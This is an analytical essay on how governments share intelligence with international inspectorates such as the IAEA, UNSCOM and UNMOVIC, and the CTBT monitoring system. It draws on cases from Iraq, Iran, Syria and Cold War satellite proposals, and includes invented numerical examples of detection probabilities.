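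Other tips led to places with no banned items. At some, inspectors found conventional munitions, which showed that Iraq moved ordinary weapons around the country. This made satellite pictures of trucks harder to interpret. On 5 February the American Secretary of State, Colin Powell, had shown the Council two images of a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was cleaning up before an inspection. Blix pointed out that the images were several weeks apart, and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

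Intelligence agencies also claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile units. Blix told the Council on 7 March that inspectors looking for these had seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment (Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*). Inspectors also used ground-penetrating radar in several places to search for underground factories and found none.

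Blix added that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors. The IAEA, which had the same complaint, repeatedly asked governments for information it could act on. It received more towards the end, but the amount remained limited. In hindsight, it is more likely that governments had few good leads to give than that they were holding back to protect their sources. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that there was no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

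### Why the findings did not prevent the war

On 7 March, twelve days before the war began, ElBaradei told the Council that three months of inspections had produced "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

The inspectors had not finished their work. The IAEA estimated that it needed another two to three months to give the Council a credible assurance, and Blix also spoke of needing months. On 17 March the IAEA had to withdraw its staff because military action was imminent. When Blix presented UNMOVIC's programme of further work to the Council two days later, his inspectors had already left (Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*).

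More time might not have been enough, because it is very hard to prove that a large country has no hidden weapons. UNMOVIC had found only a small number of empty chemical munitions, but an Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix could neither assume that the agent existed nor rule it out. Iraq said it had destroyed its old weapons on its own in 1991, so inspectors were trying to measure what workers had poured into the ground twelve years earlier. The claim that Iraq moved its weapons by truck made the problem worse, because a government that accepted the claim could expect inspectors to find empty sites even if Iraq had weapons.

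Iraq had also broken some of the rules. Experts from several countries concluded that its Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and by 7 March Iraq had destroyed 34 of the missiles under supervision. Supporters of the war could cite the violation, while opponents could argue that the destruction proved inspections were working.

Finally, the inspectors could only advise. Blix told the Council that they had to base their reports on evidence they could examine and present publicly, whereas governments had many other sources. The American and British governments trusted their own intelligence more, and they had an army on Iraq's border. The IAEA's checks showed other governments that two important claims were weak. That may have helped those governments decide not to support the war, but the IAEA had no way to stop it.

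### The leaked graph of 2012

The IAEA was at least able to examine the Niger papers before it described them to the Council. In November 2012 the Associated Press (AP) published a graph, said to be Iranian, with calculations of a nuclear weapon's explosive yield. The AP reported that officials "from a country critical of Iran's atomic program" had leaked it to strengthen the argument for stopping Iran.

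Two physicists, Yousaf Butt and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, soon pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the graph contained a very large numerical error. The error might mean that somebody had forged the graph, but real scientists also make mistakes. Hibbs argued that the graph could not add to the case against Iran, because outsiders knew too little about it. He believed from his conversations in Vienna that the IAEA had probably already seen the graph and discussed whether it was genuine.

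The Director General, Yukiya Amano, refused to confirm or deny this. Either answer would have revealed something about the IAEA's confidential files, and Hibbs approved of the refusal. But it left the public unable to tell whether the IAEA relied on the graph, doubted it or had rejected it. Within days, Iran's ambassador was using the affair to attack the IAEA's use of intelligence in general. Some people in Vienna also speculated that Israeli or Western officials had leaked the graph to spoil negotiations with Iran, though nobody has proved it. Even when the IAEA declines to use a doubtful document, it cannot stop the supplier from giving it to a newspaper.

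### How UNSCOM came to serve American intelligence

UNMOVIC's predecessor, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), began work in Iraq in 1991 and relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. It also needed intelligence from governments, because Iraq was hiding weapons and records. Inspectors often went to a site because of a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and by June 1992 they were running out of leads, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992).

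UNSCOM later began eavesdropping on the Iraqi security units that were hiding weapons and documents from its inspectors. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors carried commercial radio scanners in 1996 and 1997, and that UNSCOM sent the intercepted messages to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. Time reported that the scanners came from Mossad, and that by the end of 1997 UNSCOM's leaders feared for the safety of the inspectors carrying them. The United States took control of the operation in 1998, according to Vest and Madsen (1999), who noted that press accounts agreed little on which agencies and techniques it involved.

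The same units guarded Saddam Hussein, so their messages were also valuable to a government that wanted to bomb or overthrow his regime. The United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts that concerned banned weapons and kept the rest to itself. The Washington Post and The Boston Globe revealed the eavesdropping on 6 January 1999. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the newspapers reported that the material had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed listening equipment, said that UNSCOM had asked for it, and described the additional intelligence as a by-product. It denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam Hussein, Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*.

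Two months later, Gellman (1999) described in The Washington Post a second operation that UNSCOM had apparently never agreed to. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and in March 1996 it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. American technicians built the stations. According to Gellman's sources, the technicians were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the stations and placed some stations where the antennas could pick up microwave links between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The messages were mostly ordinary military traffic, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its soldiers.

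The evidence for this second operation is weaker. Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials, and the American government would neither confirm nor deny his account. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, found it hard to believe, because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Ekeus, his successor Richard Butler and the United Nations Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of any such operation. But their denials are weak evidence against Gellman's account, since he reported that the Americans had deliberately hidden the operation from Ekeus and Butler.

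Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying for years, and the confirmed operation alone shows that the charge was partly true. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and stopped the monitoring in October, before the newspapers published anything, so the disclosures did not end the inspections. They mainly made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC in December 1999. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of the official British investigation of the war, connects that decision with the spying allegations.

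Iraq then refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three more years, mainly because the Council had offered no certain end to sanctions. During the four years without inspectors, the IAEA kept studying satellite images but considered them no substitute for visits. Other governments had to rely largely on their own intelligence, with no inspectors to correct it. The spying may therefore have contributed to the errors of 2002, although Iraq might have kept the inspectors out anyway.

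### UNMOVIC's rules

UNMOVIC's organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), which the Security Council approved, was meant to prevent a repetition. Most staff would be United Nations employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Experts who joined for particular inspections would take UNMOVIC's training and receive United Nations contracts. Governments could lend experts free of charge only in special circumstances and with the Executive Chairman's express approval.

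Only the chairman of UNMOVIC and one office would receive intelligence from governments. The official in charge of the office would assess it critically and share sensitive material only with the chairman and people he named. Intelligence had to flow "one-way only", so that governments gave UNMOVIC information and received none in return.

These rules would have prohibited both UNSCOM operations, since the first sent intercepts to national agencies and the second used technicians secretly working for one. But a government willing to break the rules could still recruit a United Nations employee. The plan also let UNMOVIC tell governments what information it particularly wanted, which gave them some idea of what it was investigating. And UNMOVIC still depended on national equipment. In early 2003 it used American U-2 and French Mirage surveillance aircraft, and a government that operates a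 plane may be able to keep the pictures it takes.

Inspectors also reveal something to a government whenever they follow up its tip, even if they refuse to discuss the tip with it, and no rule on staffing can prevent this. If a government reports a suspicious building and inspectors go there a week later, the government learns that they took its tip seriously. If they then report finding nothing, it learns that the tip was probably wrong. Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, the former IAEA officials whom Jenkins quotes, insist that the IAEA must not become a "feedback loop" for intelligence agencies.

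### The alleged leaks around Iran

In 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents. According to OODA Loop's summary, *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes*, senior Iranian officials circulated the documents between 2004 and 2006 and used them to prepare cover stories and falsify records. The newspaper relied on Middle Eastern intelligence officials and its own review of papers reportedly from the archive that Israel stole in 2018. Neither Iran nor the IAEA had commented.

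The report is credible, because reporters saw documents and the archive also contained folders for keeping Iran's answers to inspectors consistent. But it relies on papers supplied by a government hostile to Iran, so it is not independent confirmation. Even if IAEA documents were in Tehran, that would not show who leaked them. An employee in Vienna or a diplomat from a Board member state could have done it, or Iranian hackers might have taken them without an insider's help.

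The opposite accusation came from Iran on 10 June 2025, two days before the Board found Iran in non-compliance. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* reported claims that Iran's Fars news agency attributed to an unnamed source in Iranian intelligence. The source said that Iranian agents had acquired a secret Israeli archive, and that it showed the IAEA passing Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. Fars also alleged that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

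This is weaker evidence than the Journal had. The TASS report includes no copies of the documents and no second source, and Iran had an obvious reason to discredit the IAEA that week. Even if the Israeli files contain Iranian letters, Israel could have stolen them from computers in Tehran or Vienna. Some of the scientists' names were already public. The Security Council had put Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was assassinated in 2020, on a sanctions list in 2007.

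Inspectors could check the Niger letters by comparing signatures and detect the uranium at Turquzabad by taking dust samples, but neither method can show who has read a confidential letter. Investigators would need the IAEA's access records, interviews with its staff, and the original files that Israel and Iran each say they took from the other. Neither country has much reason to hand over those files. An inspected state that believes such an accusation, or finds it useful, can refuse to let its scientists talk to inspectors. In Iraq, interviews like these helped the IAEA work out what the aluminium tubes were for.

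## Who gains when a state can choose what to disclose?

Every tip that inspectors followed in Iraq and Iran came from a source that could have withheld it, usually a government. Governments also choose when to share a tip and which states to report on, and outsiders rarely learn what they have held back. Carnegie and Carson's theory of how states make these choices predicts that an inspectorate that can keep secrets will receive more intelligence, and that most of it will concern rivals of the states that supply it.

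### The disclosure dilemma

A state that reveals a violation may gain what Carnegie and Carson call an "incrimination benefit", because other governments may punish the violator or press it to stop. It may also incur an "adaptation cost" if the violator, or anyone else the state is watching, changes its behaviour to avoid detection. When both are substantial, the state faces a disclosure dilemma. In the 1990s, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia. Their release exposed the killings but also alerted Serb forces, who returned to the graves and removed evidence.

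American officials faced the same dilemma over Pakistan in 1978. Carnegie and Carson recount that the officials had clear indications that Pakistan had misled them about a secret nuclear weapons programme. In internal debates, they recognised that disclosing this would help other governments act against the programme, but they kept the information to themselves.

Showing the evidence only to close allies protects the source but persuades too few governments. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence on a nuclear programme, but it could also need support from countries such as Ghana and Estonia to win a vote on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

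Publishing a conclusion without the evidence is not much better. Good Authority's *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations* describes two cases from the same week in 2019. An American intelligence agency accused Russia of secret nuclear tests but gave no details, and Moscow called the claim groundless. The American military did release evidence, a video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a damaged tanker. Even some allies questioned the American interpretation, because the video was ambiguous and nothing else confirmed it.

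A government can occasionally publish one source and hide another. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States showed the United Nations its aerial photographs but not its reports from Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence, as War on the Rocks points out. This works only if the source the government is willing to expose is convincing by itself.

### The decision tree

Suppose a government has intercepted messages about an undeclared reactor in another country. In Carnegie and Carson's decision tree, the government first considers whether it would benefit from exposing the reactor. If not, perhaps because an ally is building the reactor, it stays silent. If so, it considers whether publishing the intercepts would harm it. If publishing would do no harm, for instance because the other country has already stopped using those channels, the government can publish them.

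If publication would be harmful, the government looks for an international body that can both protect the intercepts and assess them credibly. If it finds one, it shares the intercepts with that body; otherwise it usually keeps them to itself.

Suppose that exposing the reactor is worth 10 to the government, but publishing the intercepts would lose it intelligence worth 15. Publishing would leave it 5 worse off, so it does not publish. Telling an inspectorate might be worth only 8, because the inspectors might not get into the building, but if the inspectorate guards its files well, the expected loss of intelligence might be only 3. The government would then be 5 better off sharing the intercepts with the inspectorate.

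The inspectorate does not have to be leak-proof for this to work. In the example, sharing is worthwhile as long as the expected damage is below 8. An official at one international organisation admitted to Carnegie and Carson that its members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. Its precautions were still useful because they kept most other states out.

Other governments must also trust the inspectorate's judgement, since they will see its conclusions but not the intercepts. Technical expertise and a record of rejecting bad information both help. The IAEA showed in 2003 that the Niger letters were forged, which gave sceptical governments a reason to believe it when it found other intelligence credible.

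The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia is Carnegie and Carson's main example outside arms control. The American government helped set up the tribunal but at first refused to give it intelligence linking senior leaders to atrocities. After the tribunal adopted rules to protect confidential material, American officials shared more, which helped prosecutors indict the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some procedure for handling sensitive information.

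### Did the IAEA's reforms bring in more intelligence?

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson 2019) tests the theory on the IAEA by comparing the periods before and after the agency's reforms of the early 1990s. Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence that states gave to the IAEA and examined every known case of a state pursuing nuclear weapons. After the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more with it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), a chapter of their book, presents the same findings.

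The first result fits the history. Before 1991 the IAEA was reluctant to accept outside information, and by 1993 its staff were showing American satellite images to the Board. But the discovery of Iraq's secret programme may have caused both the IAEA's reforms and the increase in sharing. It embarrassed the IAEA into changing its procedures. It showed governments how much inspectors could miss without their help, so they might have shared more after 1991 even if the IAEA had not improved its security.

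Secret disclosures are also hard to count, because researchers can include only those that somebody later revealed. The IAEA and its members discussed outside information more openly after 1991, so part of the increase in recorded disclosures could be due to this openness.

The fall in suspected facilities is harder still to attribute to the reforms. Around the same time, South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other, and war and inspections destroyed most of Iraq's programme. The end of the Cold War contributed to some of these changes and, as Carnegie and Carson argue, made the IAEA reforms politically possible. Better intelligence should also expose more suspected facilities at first, before it deters states from building new ones. A fall could therefore mean that fewer states were cheating or that cheaters were hiding their work better.

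Carnegie and Carson's work on other organisations makes the causal claim more plausible. They report that firms and governments disclosed more commercially sensitive information to the World Trade Organization after it improved its protection of business secrets, which the shock of Iraq cannot explain. If the theory is right, better protection should also increase sharing about rivals more than about friends, whereas a general shift in attitudes after the Cold War might have increased both. Comparing the two is a better test than looking at the overall rise, but few states have ever pursued nuclear weapons, so even a clear pattern would depend on a handful of cases.

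### Shielding friends

An inspectorate that keeps intelligence secret makes sharing less risky, but it does not give a state a reason to share when disclosure would bring no benefit. In the invented example, suppose the reactor belongs to an ally and exposing it would leave the government 5 worse off, for instance by weakening a military partner. The government would then withhold the intercepts even if the inspectorate could remove all risk to its sources. It would also withhold evidence of its own violations.

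Better confidentiality therefore helps the inspectorate detect more violations and gives the states that supply intelligence more influence over which violations it investigates. Carnegie and Carson compare this influence to a spigot that informed states can turn on and off. These states don't need to bribe, threaten or instruct the inspectors, who may assess every document fairly and still spend most of their time on one group of countries.

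Selective disclosure is hard to prove because others normally cannot see the intelligence a state withholds. If France gives a tribunal evidence against one Serbian leader, the judges cannot tell whether France also has evidence against another. Carnegie and Carson suggest that this uncertainty may protect an international body's reputation, since nobody can show how unbalanced its information is. That helps the body keep working, but it does little to reassure a state that suspects bias and cannot measure it.

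*Briefly Noted* (2021), a book review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, states that the United States has shared more intelligence with the IAEA than any other state, and that this has led the IAEA to scrutinise Iran more closely and American allies such as Pakistan less closely. The comparison exaggerates the effect of intelligence. Iran belongs to the NPT and must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, while Pakistan never joined, so the IAEA may inspect only particular facilities there. Inspectors would have had no right to inspect Pakistan's weapons programme even if the United States had shared complete intelligence on it.

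Governments also keep quiet about violations for reasons other than friendship. In their 2014 presentation *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson modelled a state that knows about a violation and must decide whether to publicise it. Publicity may push the violator to stop, but other states also learn from it that the rules are weaker than they thought and that a neighbour may soon be dangerous. Some may then seek nuclear weapons too. The model predicts that the informed state will conceal the violation when it expects the violator to carry on and others to follow. Carnegie and Carson applied the model to thirteen nuclear programmes that American intelligence had discovered before the states openly demonstrated a weapon.

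| | Violator expected to stop | Violator not expected to stop |
|---|---|---|
| High risk that others would follow | Publicise: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea, South Africa | Conceal: Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990 |
| Low risk that others would follow | Publicise: Algeria, Libya | Publicise: Brazil, Argentina |

Washington publicised the programmes of Taiwan and South Korea, which depended on American protection, but kept quiet about India, which was not an ally. Friendship therefore does not explain this pattern well. The cases suggest that a state may expose a friend if it expects the friend to give in, though the division between publicised and unpublicised programmes is crude, since American officials also pressed Taiwan and South Korea in private.

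Israel fits both explanations, because it was a friend of the United States and was not going to give up its weapons. American intelligence concluded in the late 1960s that Israel could make nuclear weapons, when governments were deciding whether to join the NPT. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, thought that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Secrecy may have kept some Arab governments from seeking weapons of their own, but it also meant they considered the treaty without knowing what Washington knew about their neighbour.

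### Al-Kibar: evidence after the bombing

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. On 24 April 2008, more than seven months later, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor. American officials said the reactor had not yet started operating and had contained no nuclear material.

Under the decision tree, the IAEA should have heard about the building in Syria much sooner, because Syria was hostile to both Israel and the United States and the IAEA had been handling intelligence for more than fifteen years. Washington had also known about the building before the attack. In *White House Had Extensive Discussions with Israel Before Airstrike on Syrian Reactor*, Sanger (2008) cited a senior official on how closely the American and Israeli governments had consulted.

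Protecting sources does not seem to have been the main reason for the silence. Before the attack, Israel could not tell the IAEA about the reactor without giving up the option of surprise, because a request from inspectors would have warned Syria that somebody had found it. Syria could then have stalled while its engineers finished and fuelled the reactor, after which bombing it might have spread radioactive material. After the attack, American officials stayed silent because they feared that publicity would provoke Syria into retaliating, according to The Washington Times (2008).

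Carnegie and Carson deliberately leave many such considerations, including private diplomacy and domestic politics, out of their theory, which keeps it simple. But al-Kibar shows a weakness in how the theory treats timing. The United States did eventually share its evidence with the IAEA, as the theory predicts, but only when the evidence had become much less useful to inspectors.

According to the Washington Institute, within days of the bombing Syria had demolished what remained of the building, bulldozed the site and put up a new building on the rubble. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. Syria attributed the particles to Israeli missiles and refused to let the inspectors return. An inspector at the original building could probably have determined in a day whether it was a reactor, but the IAEA concluded only in May 2011 that it very likely was. The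 Board found Syria in non-compliance the following month by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions.

In *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* (2008), ElBaradei deplored the delay in sharing intelligence and objected that Israel's use of force undermined "the due process of verification". He repeated the complaint to the Board in June, according to UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria* (2008). However, the delay broke no clear rule, because members don't have to share their intelligence.

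An earlier tip might not have prevented the attack. Syria had no Additional Protocol and could have refused access, as North Korea did in 1993. But the Board would have discussed the building while it was still standing, and commercial satellites could have photographed any attempt to dismantle it.

The American government also chose how to present the evidence. Its briefings included a CIA video with photographs from inside the building during construction, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), the administration said it had good reason to believe that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. The statement did not mention that the site had no plant for extracting plutonium. Intelligence officials acknowledged this to reporters, according to The Washington Times, and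 had little confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme because of it.

### Fordow: evidence before the plant opened

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in a letter on 21 September 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced at a summit in Pittsburgh that Iran had been building the plant in secret for years. American officials said the three countries' intelligence services had been watching the site for some time and had wanted to be sure of its purpose. They believed Iran had sent the letter because it had discovered that the site was no longer secret.

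There was a good case for waiting. A tunnel in a mountain could be a military store or a command post, so accusing Iran too early would have let it choose an innocent explanation and move the centrifuges elsewhere. The services could also keep collecting intelligence as long as Iran thought the site was secret. Once Iran had declared the plant, the services had much less to lose by talking about it.

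Waiting also had diplomatic advantages. The announcement came a week before talks with Iran in Geneva, and the three governments had their evidence ready when Iran's letter arrived. In November the Board voted 25 to 3 to urge Iran to stop building the plant, with Russia and China in favour. Iran's letter probably helped, because other governments did not have to take the plant's existence on trust.

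The delay did less damage in Iran than in Syria. When inspectors visited in late October 2009, construction was well advanced, but Iran had not yet installed any centrifuges. The inspectors could compare the building with Iran's design information and monitor the plant before enrichment began.

They did miss the early construction, which affected a legal dispute. Iran said it had started work on the plant in the second half of 2007, after announcing that it would no longer report new facilities at the design stage. The IAEA did not accept that Iran could change the reporting rule on its own. Satellite images also suggested that work at the site had begun earlier, when even Iran accepted the rule. An earlier tip would have let the IAEA raise the question while Iran was still digging.

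A third Iranian case shows that a state can share intelligence privately before the matter becomes public. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the United States reportedly briefed the IAEA on Iran's secret nuclear work nearly three months before an opposition group exposed it in August 2002. The IAEA still needed Iran's permission to visit the suspected sites, and its inspectors did not reach the enrichment plant at Natanz until February 2003. The inspected state can therefore use up much of the extra time that an early tip gives inspectors.

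### Is partial evidence better than none?

Acton accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for the agencies and the inspectorates, but considers it critical to effective verification. His argument suggests a reply to complaints about selective disclosure. If the IAEA refused tips from every government that also protects its allies, it would have very few left. The uranium at Turquzabad was real whatever Israel's motives for pointing to the warehouse, and ignoring the tip would not have uncovered a violation anywhere else.

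This is convincing about finding violations. Whether biased coverage also deters cheating depends on what each state expects. A rival of the United States has to assume that American agencies are looking for its secret plants and will report them. Such coverage can prevent much cheating if the states most tempted to cheat are also the most closely watched.

A protected state may also be deterred if its enemies have good intelligence. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa, which was then closer to the West, was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the report, Western governments put pressure on South Africa, and it abandoned the site. The United States might have acted more slowly if the Soviet Union had not already known.

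Private pressure can also restrain an ally. A government that hides its ally's violation from inspectors may still threaten to withdraw military protection unless the ally stops, as the United States did with South Korea in the 1970s. Other states cannot check whether the pressure worked, because they don't know about the violation or the warning.

Biased coverage deters much less cheating when all the states that can detect a certain kind of violation belong to one alliance. Its members can then expect their allies to keep quiet about their cheating, while rivals expect to be exposed. The rivals may still comply if they fear punishment, but they have less reason to admit inspectors who arrive with the alliance's intelligence. The rivals may also assume that the alliance's members are cheating, even when they are not, because their own intelligence services cannot check.

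## Does an international inspectorate make the evidence more equal?

States with weak intelligence services depend on tips from other governments, which decide what violations to report. Diplomats have proposed several ways to give these states evidence that no rival has selected. France proposed a satellite agency open to every member of the United Nations, and the Open Skies Treaty let its parties fly over one another's territory and share the photographs. The treaty banning nuclear tests has a worldwide network of sensors, and the IAEA has its own laboratories and image analysts.

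### A numerical example

An invented example helps show how much an inspectorate can do. Before gathering any intelligence, states A and B each put the chance that state C is breaking an agreement at 20 per cent. A has strong intelligence services and would detect 60 per cent of violations, while B would detect only 10 per cent. Neither ever mistakes innocent activity for a violation.

Suppose A and B both look and find nothing. Out of 100 cases like this, C is cheating in 20 and complying in 80. A misses 8 of the 20 violations, so it finds nothing in 88 cases, and C is cheating in 8 of those, or 9.1 per cent. B misses 18 violations, so it finds nothing in 98 cases, and C is cheating in 18 of those, or 18.4 per cent. Even after looking as hard as it can, B can lower its estimate of the chance that C is cheating only from 20 per cent to 18.4 per cent.

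In the same example, an inspectorate detects half of all violations, independently of what A and B detect, and tells both of them what it finds. If it finds nothing either, A's suspicion drops to 4.8 per cent and B's to 10.1 per cent. The gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to about five. B is still about twice as suspicious as A, because the inspectorate halves the violations that each of them misses.

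A better inspectorate would leave that ratio much the same but make it matter less. If it detected 90 per cent of violations, A's suspicion would be 1.0 per cent and B's 2.2 per cent, and few governments would care about the difference.

The result also depends on whether the inspectorate can detect violations that A would miss. Suppose it cannot, perhaps because both rely on satellites. A then stays at 9.1 per cent, while B still drops to 10.1 per cent. The two are almost equal, but A learns nothing new from an inspectorate it helped to pay for.

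A can also give the inspectorate tips. Suppose A passes on everything it knows about its rivals and nothing about its friends, and the inspectors confirm every tip. The inspectorate catches 80 per cent of the rivals' violations: the 60 per cent that A reports, plus half of the remaining 40 per cent. It still catches only 50 per cent of the friends' violations.

| Chance that C is cheating when nobody has found anything (invented numbers) | A's estimate | B's estimate |
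|---|---|---|
| No inspectorate | 9.1% | 18.4% |
| Inspectorate working independently of A and B | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| Inspectorate that finds only what A would find | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| Independent inspectorate with A's tips; C is A's rival | 4.8% | 4.3% |
| Independent inspectorate with A's tips; C is A's friend | 4.8% | 10.1% |

When C is A's rival, B is slightly better informed than A, because B benefits from A's tips and the inspectors' work as well as its own small chance of detecting a violation. B gains nothing from A's tips when C is A's friend.

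In real cases, inspectors often cannot confirm a tip, as in North Korea, so 80 per cent is the most that A's tips could achieve in this example. False alarms also occur, and B then has to decide whether it trusts whoever raised them.

### France's satellite agency

According to Dupuy's *The Structures and the Role of an International Agency*, the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, told the United Nations in May 1978 that disarmament should take place "under the control of all". In a memorandum, the French Government (1978) pointed out that two countries had most of the satellite information and could observe any place for as long as they chose. It proposed an international satellite monitoring agency to make such observations for everyone.

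The agency would have grown in three stages. It would have started with only a centre for interpreting images that the satellite powers gave it, then built stations to receive images directly from those powers' satellites, and eventually acquired its own satellites. Until the third stage, it would have depended on the two states whose monopoly it was supposed to end.

The agency's powers were also modest. It needed the agreement of all the parties to monitor an existing treaty. A state could report a suspected violation by another state, but the agency then needed the suspect's consent to investigate. The Security Council could also act, under its general power to investigate disputes. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, could photograph any country from orbit without anyone's consent.

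The idea was popular with governments that had no satellites. According to Dorn's *Peacekeeping Satellites* (1987), the General Assembly voted 121 to 0 in 1978 to study it, with the United States and the Soviet bloc abstaining. Governments then submitted their views, which appear in the United Nations' *Monitoring of Disarmament Agreements and Strengthening of International Security* (1979). Austria complained of the "de facto exclusion of almost all States" from observing nuclear weapons that endangered everyone.

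The United States replied that the agency was "neither feasible nor desirable", and several of its objections were serious. Members would have to agree on where to point the satellites. Requiring consensus would paralyse the agency, and few states would accept a vote on matters affecting their security. Analysts often need other kinds of intelligence to interpret a picture, and the agency would have none. Without its own satellites, it would depend on images selected by governments, which would withhold any that revealed too much about their cameras. If it bought satellites, it might cost as much as the United Nations budget.

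The American reply also warned that the agency's findings might differ from governments' own conclusions, which could weaken public confidence in arms control. But if the findings never differed, the agency would give other states little protection against American or Soviet mistakes. Austria saw the possibility of different findings as an advantage, arguing that in a crisis an independent judgement might keep a nuclear power from starting a war over a misreading of its own data.

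A group of government experts held three sessions on the plan in 1980, according to UNODA's *The Implications of Establishing an International Satellite Monitoring Agency* (1983). *Peacekeeping Satellites for the United Nations* (Dorn, 1986) reports that they found it technically feasible, lawful and affordable. This won over neither superpower, and when the General Assembly voted 126 to 9 in 1982 to request a report on practical arrangements, the Soviet Union now voted against and the United States abstained. Moscow objected to setting up monitoring that had no link to actual disarmament. By 1987, Dorn noted, the Assembly had not formally considered the proposal for four years.

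The agency failed mainly because the two states best able to provide it did not need it. France was asking the satellite powers to help everyone else while learning little themselves, as in the example of the inspectorate that finds only what A would find. Meanwhile, France was developing its own satellites. *European Satellite Surveillance Urged by France's CNES Head* (1981) describes the civilian SPOT satellite, then already in production, and plans for a military counterpart.

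### Open Skies flights

Aircraft are much cheaper than satellites. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called it a "bald espionage plot", as Dorn recounts. After the Cold War, NATO members and former members of the Warsaw Pact revived the idea in the Open Skies Treaty, which they signed in 1992 and which took effect in 2002.

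The Open Skies Treaty let each party fly unarmed aircraft over any part of another's territory at short notice. The parties agreed in advance on the cameras, which could show details as small as about 30 centimetres across. A state without a suitable aircraft could use another party's. Any party could obtain copies of the pictures from any flight, even if it had taken no part.

Officials from the observed country travelled on board, so that country would have found it much harder to dismiss a photograph as a forgery. But it knew the flight was coming and could move a truck under cover beforehand. Flights were also too infrequent to follow a site from day to day.

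The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021. The remaining parties can still fly over one another, but not over the two countries with by far the largest nuclear arsenals. The United States could make up for the lost flights with its satellites, but most of its smaller allies could not.

### The test ban's shared sensors

The nuclear test ban has come closest to giving every state the same evidence. In early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year under a complete ban, and Moscow offered three. Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative* that seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and that an inspection was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. An international Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods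 that became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996.

The treaty's International Monitoring System (IMS) uses four kinds of sensor. Seismic stations record ground movement, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-pitched sound in the air. Radionuclide stations provide the best evidence that an explosion was nuclear. They collect radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to detect gases that can escape from an underground explosion.

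According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the negotiators settled on 170 seismic, 11 hydroacoustic, 60 infrasound and 80 radionuclide stations. Including laboratories, the system will have 337 facilities. The CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna that runs the network, reports that 307 were operating by February 2026.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary written from the American side, the treaty's Technical Secretariat must give all parties equal and timely access to all the data it stores, including the raw signals. If a party asks, the Secretariat must also share its processing techniques. It may not say whether a state has broken the treaty. Each government judges that for itself, and an Executive Council of 51 members decides whether to send inspectors.

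IAEA staff draw conclusions from information that most members never see. Under the test ban treaty, by contrast, a party that distrusts the Secretariat can analyse the raw data itself. This requires seismologists, and a poor country may have few, so in practice it may still rely on the Secretariat's reports or on a friendly government.

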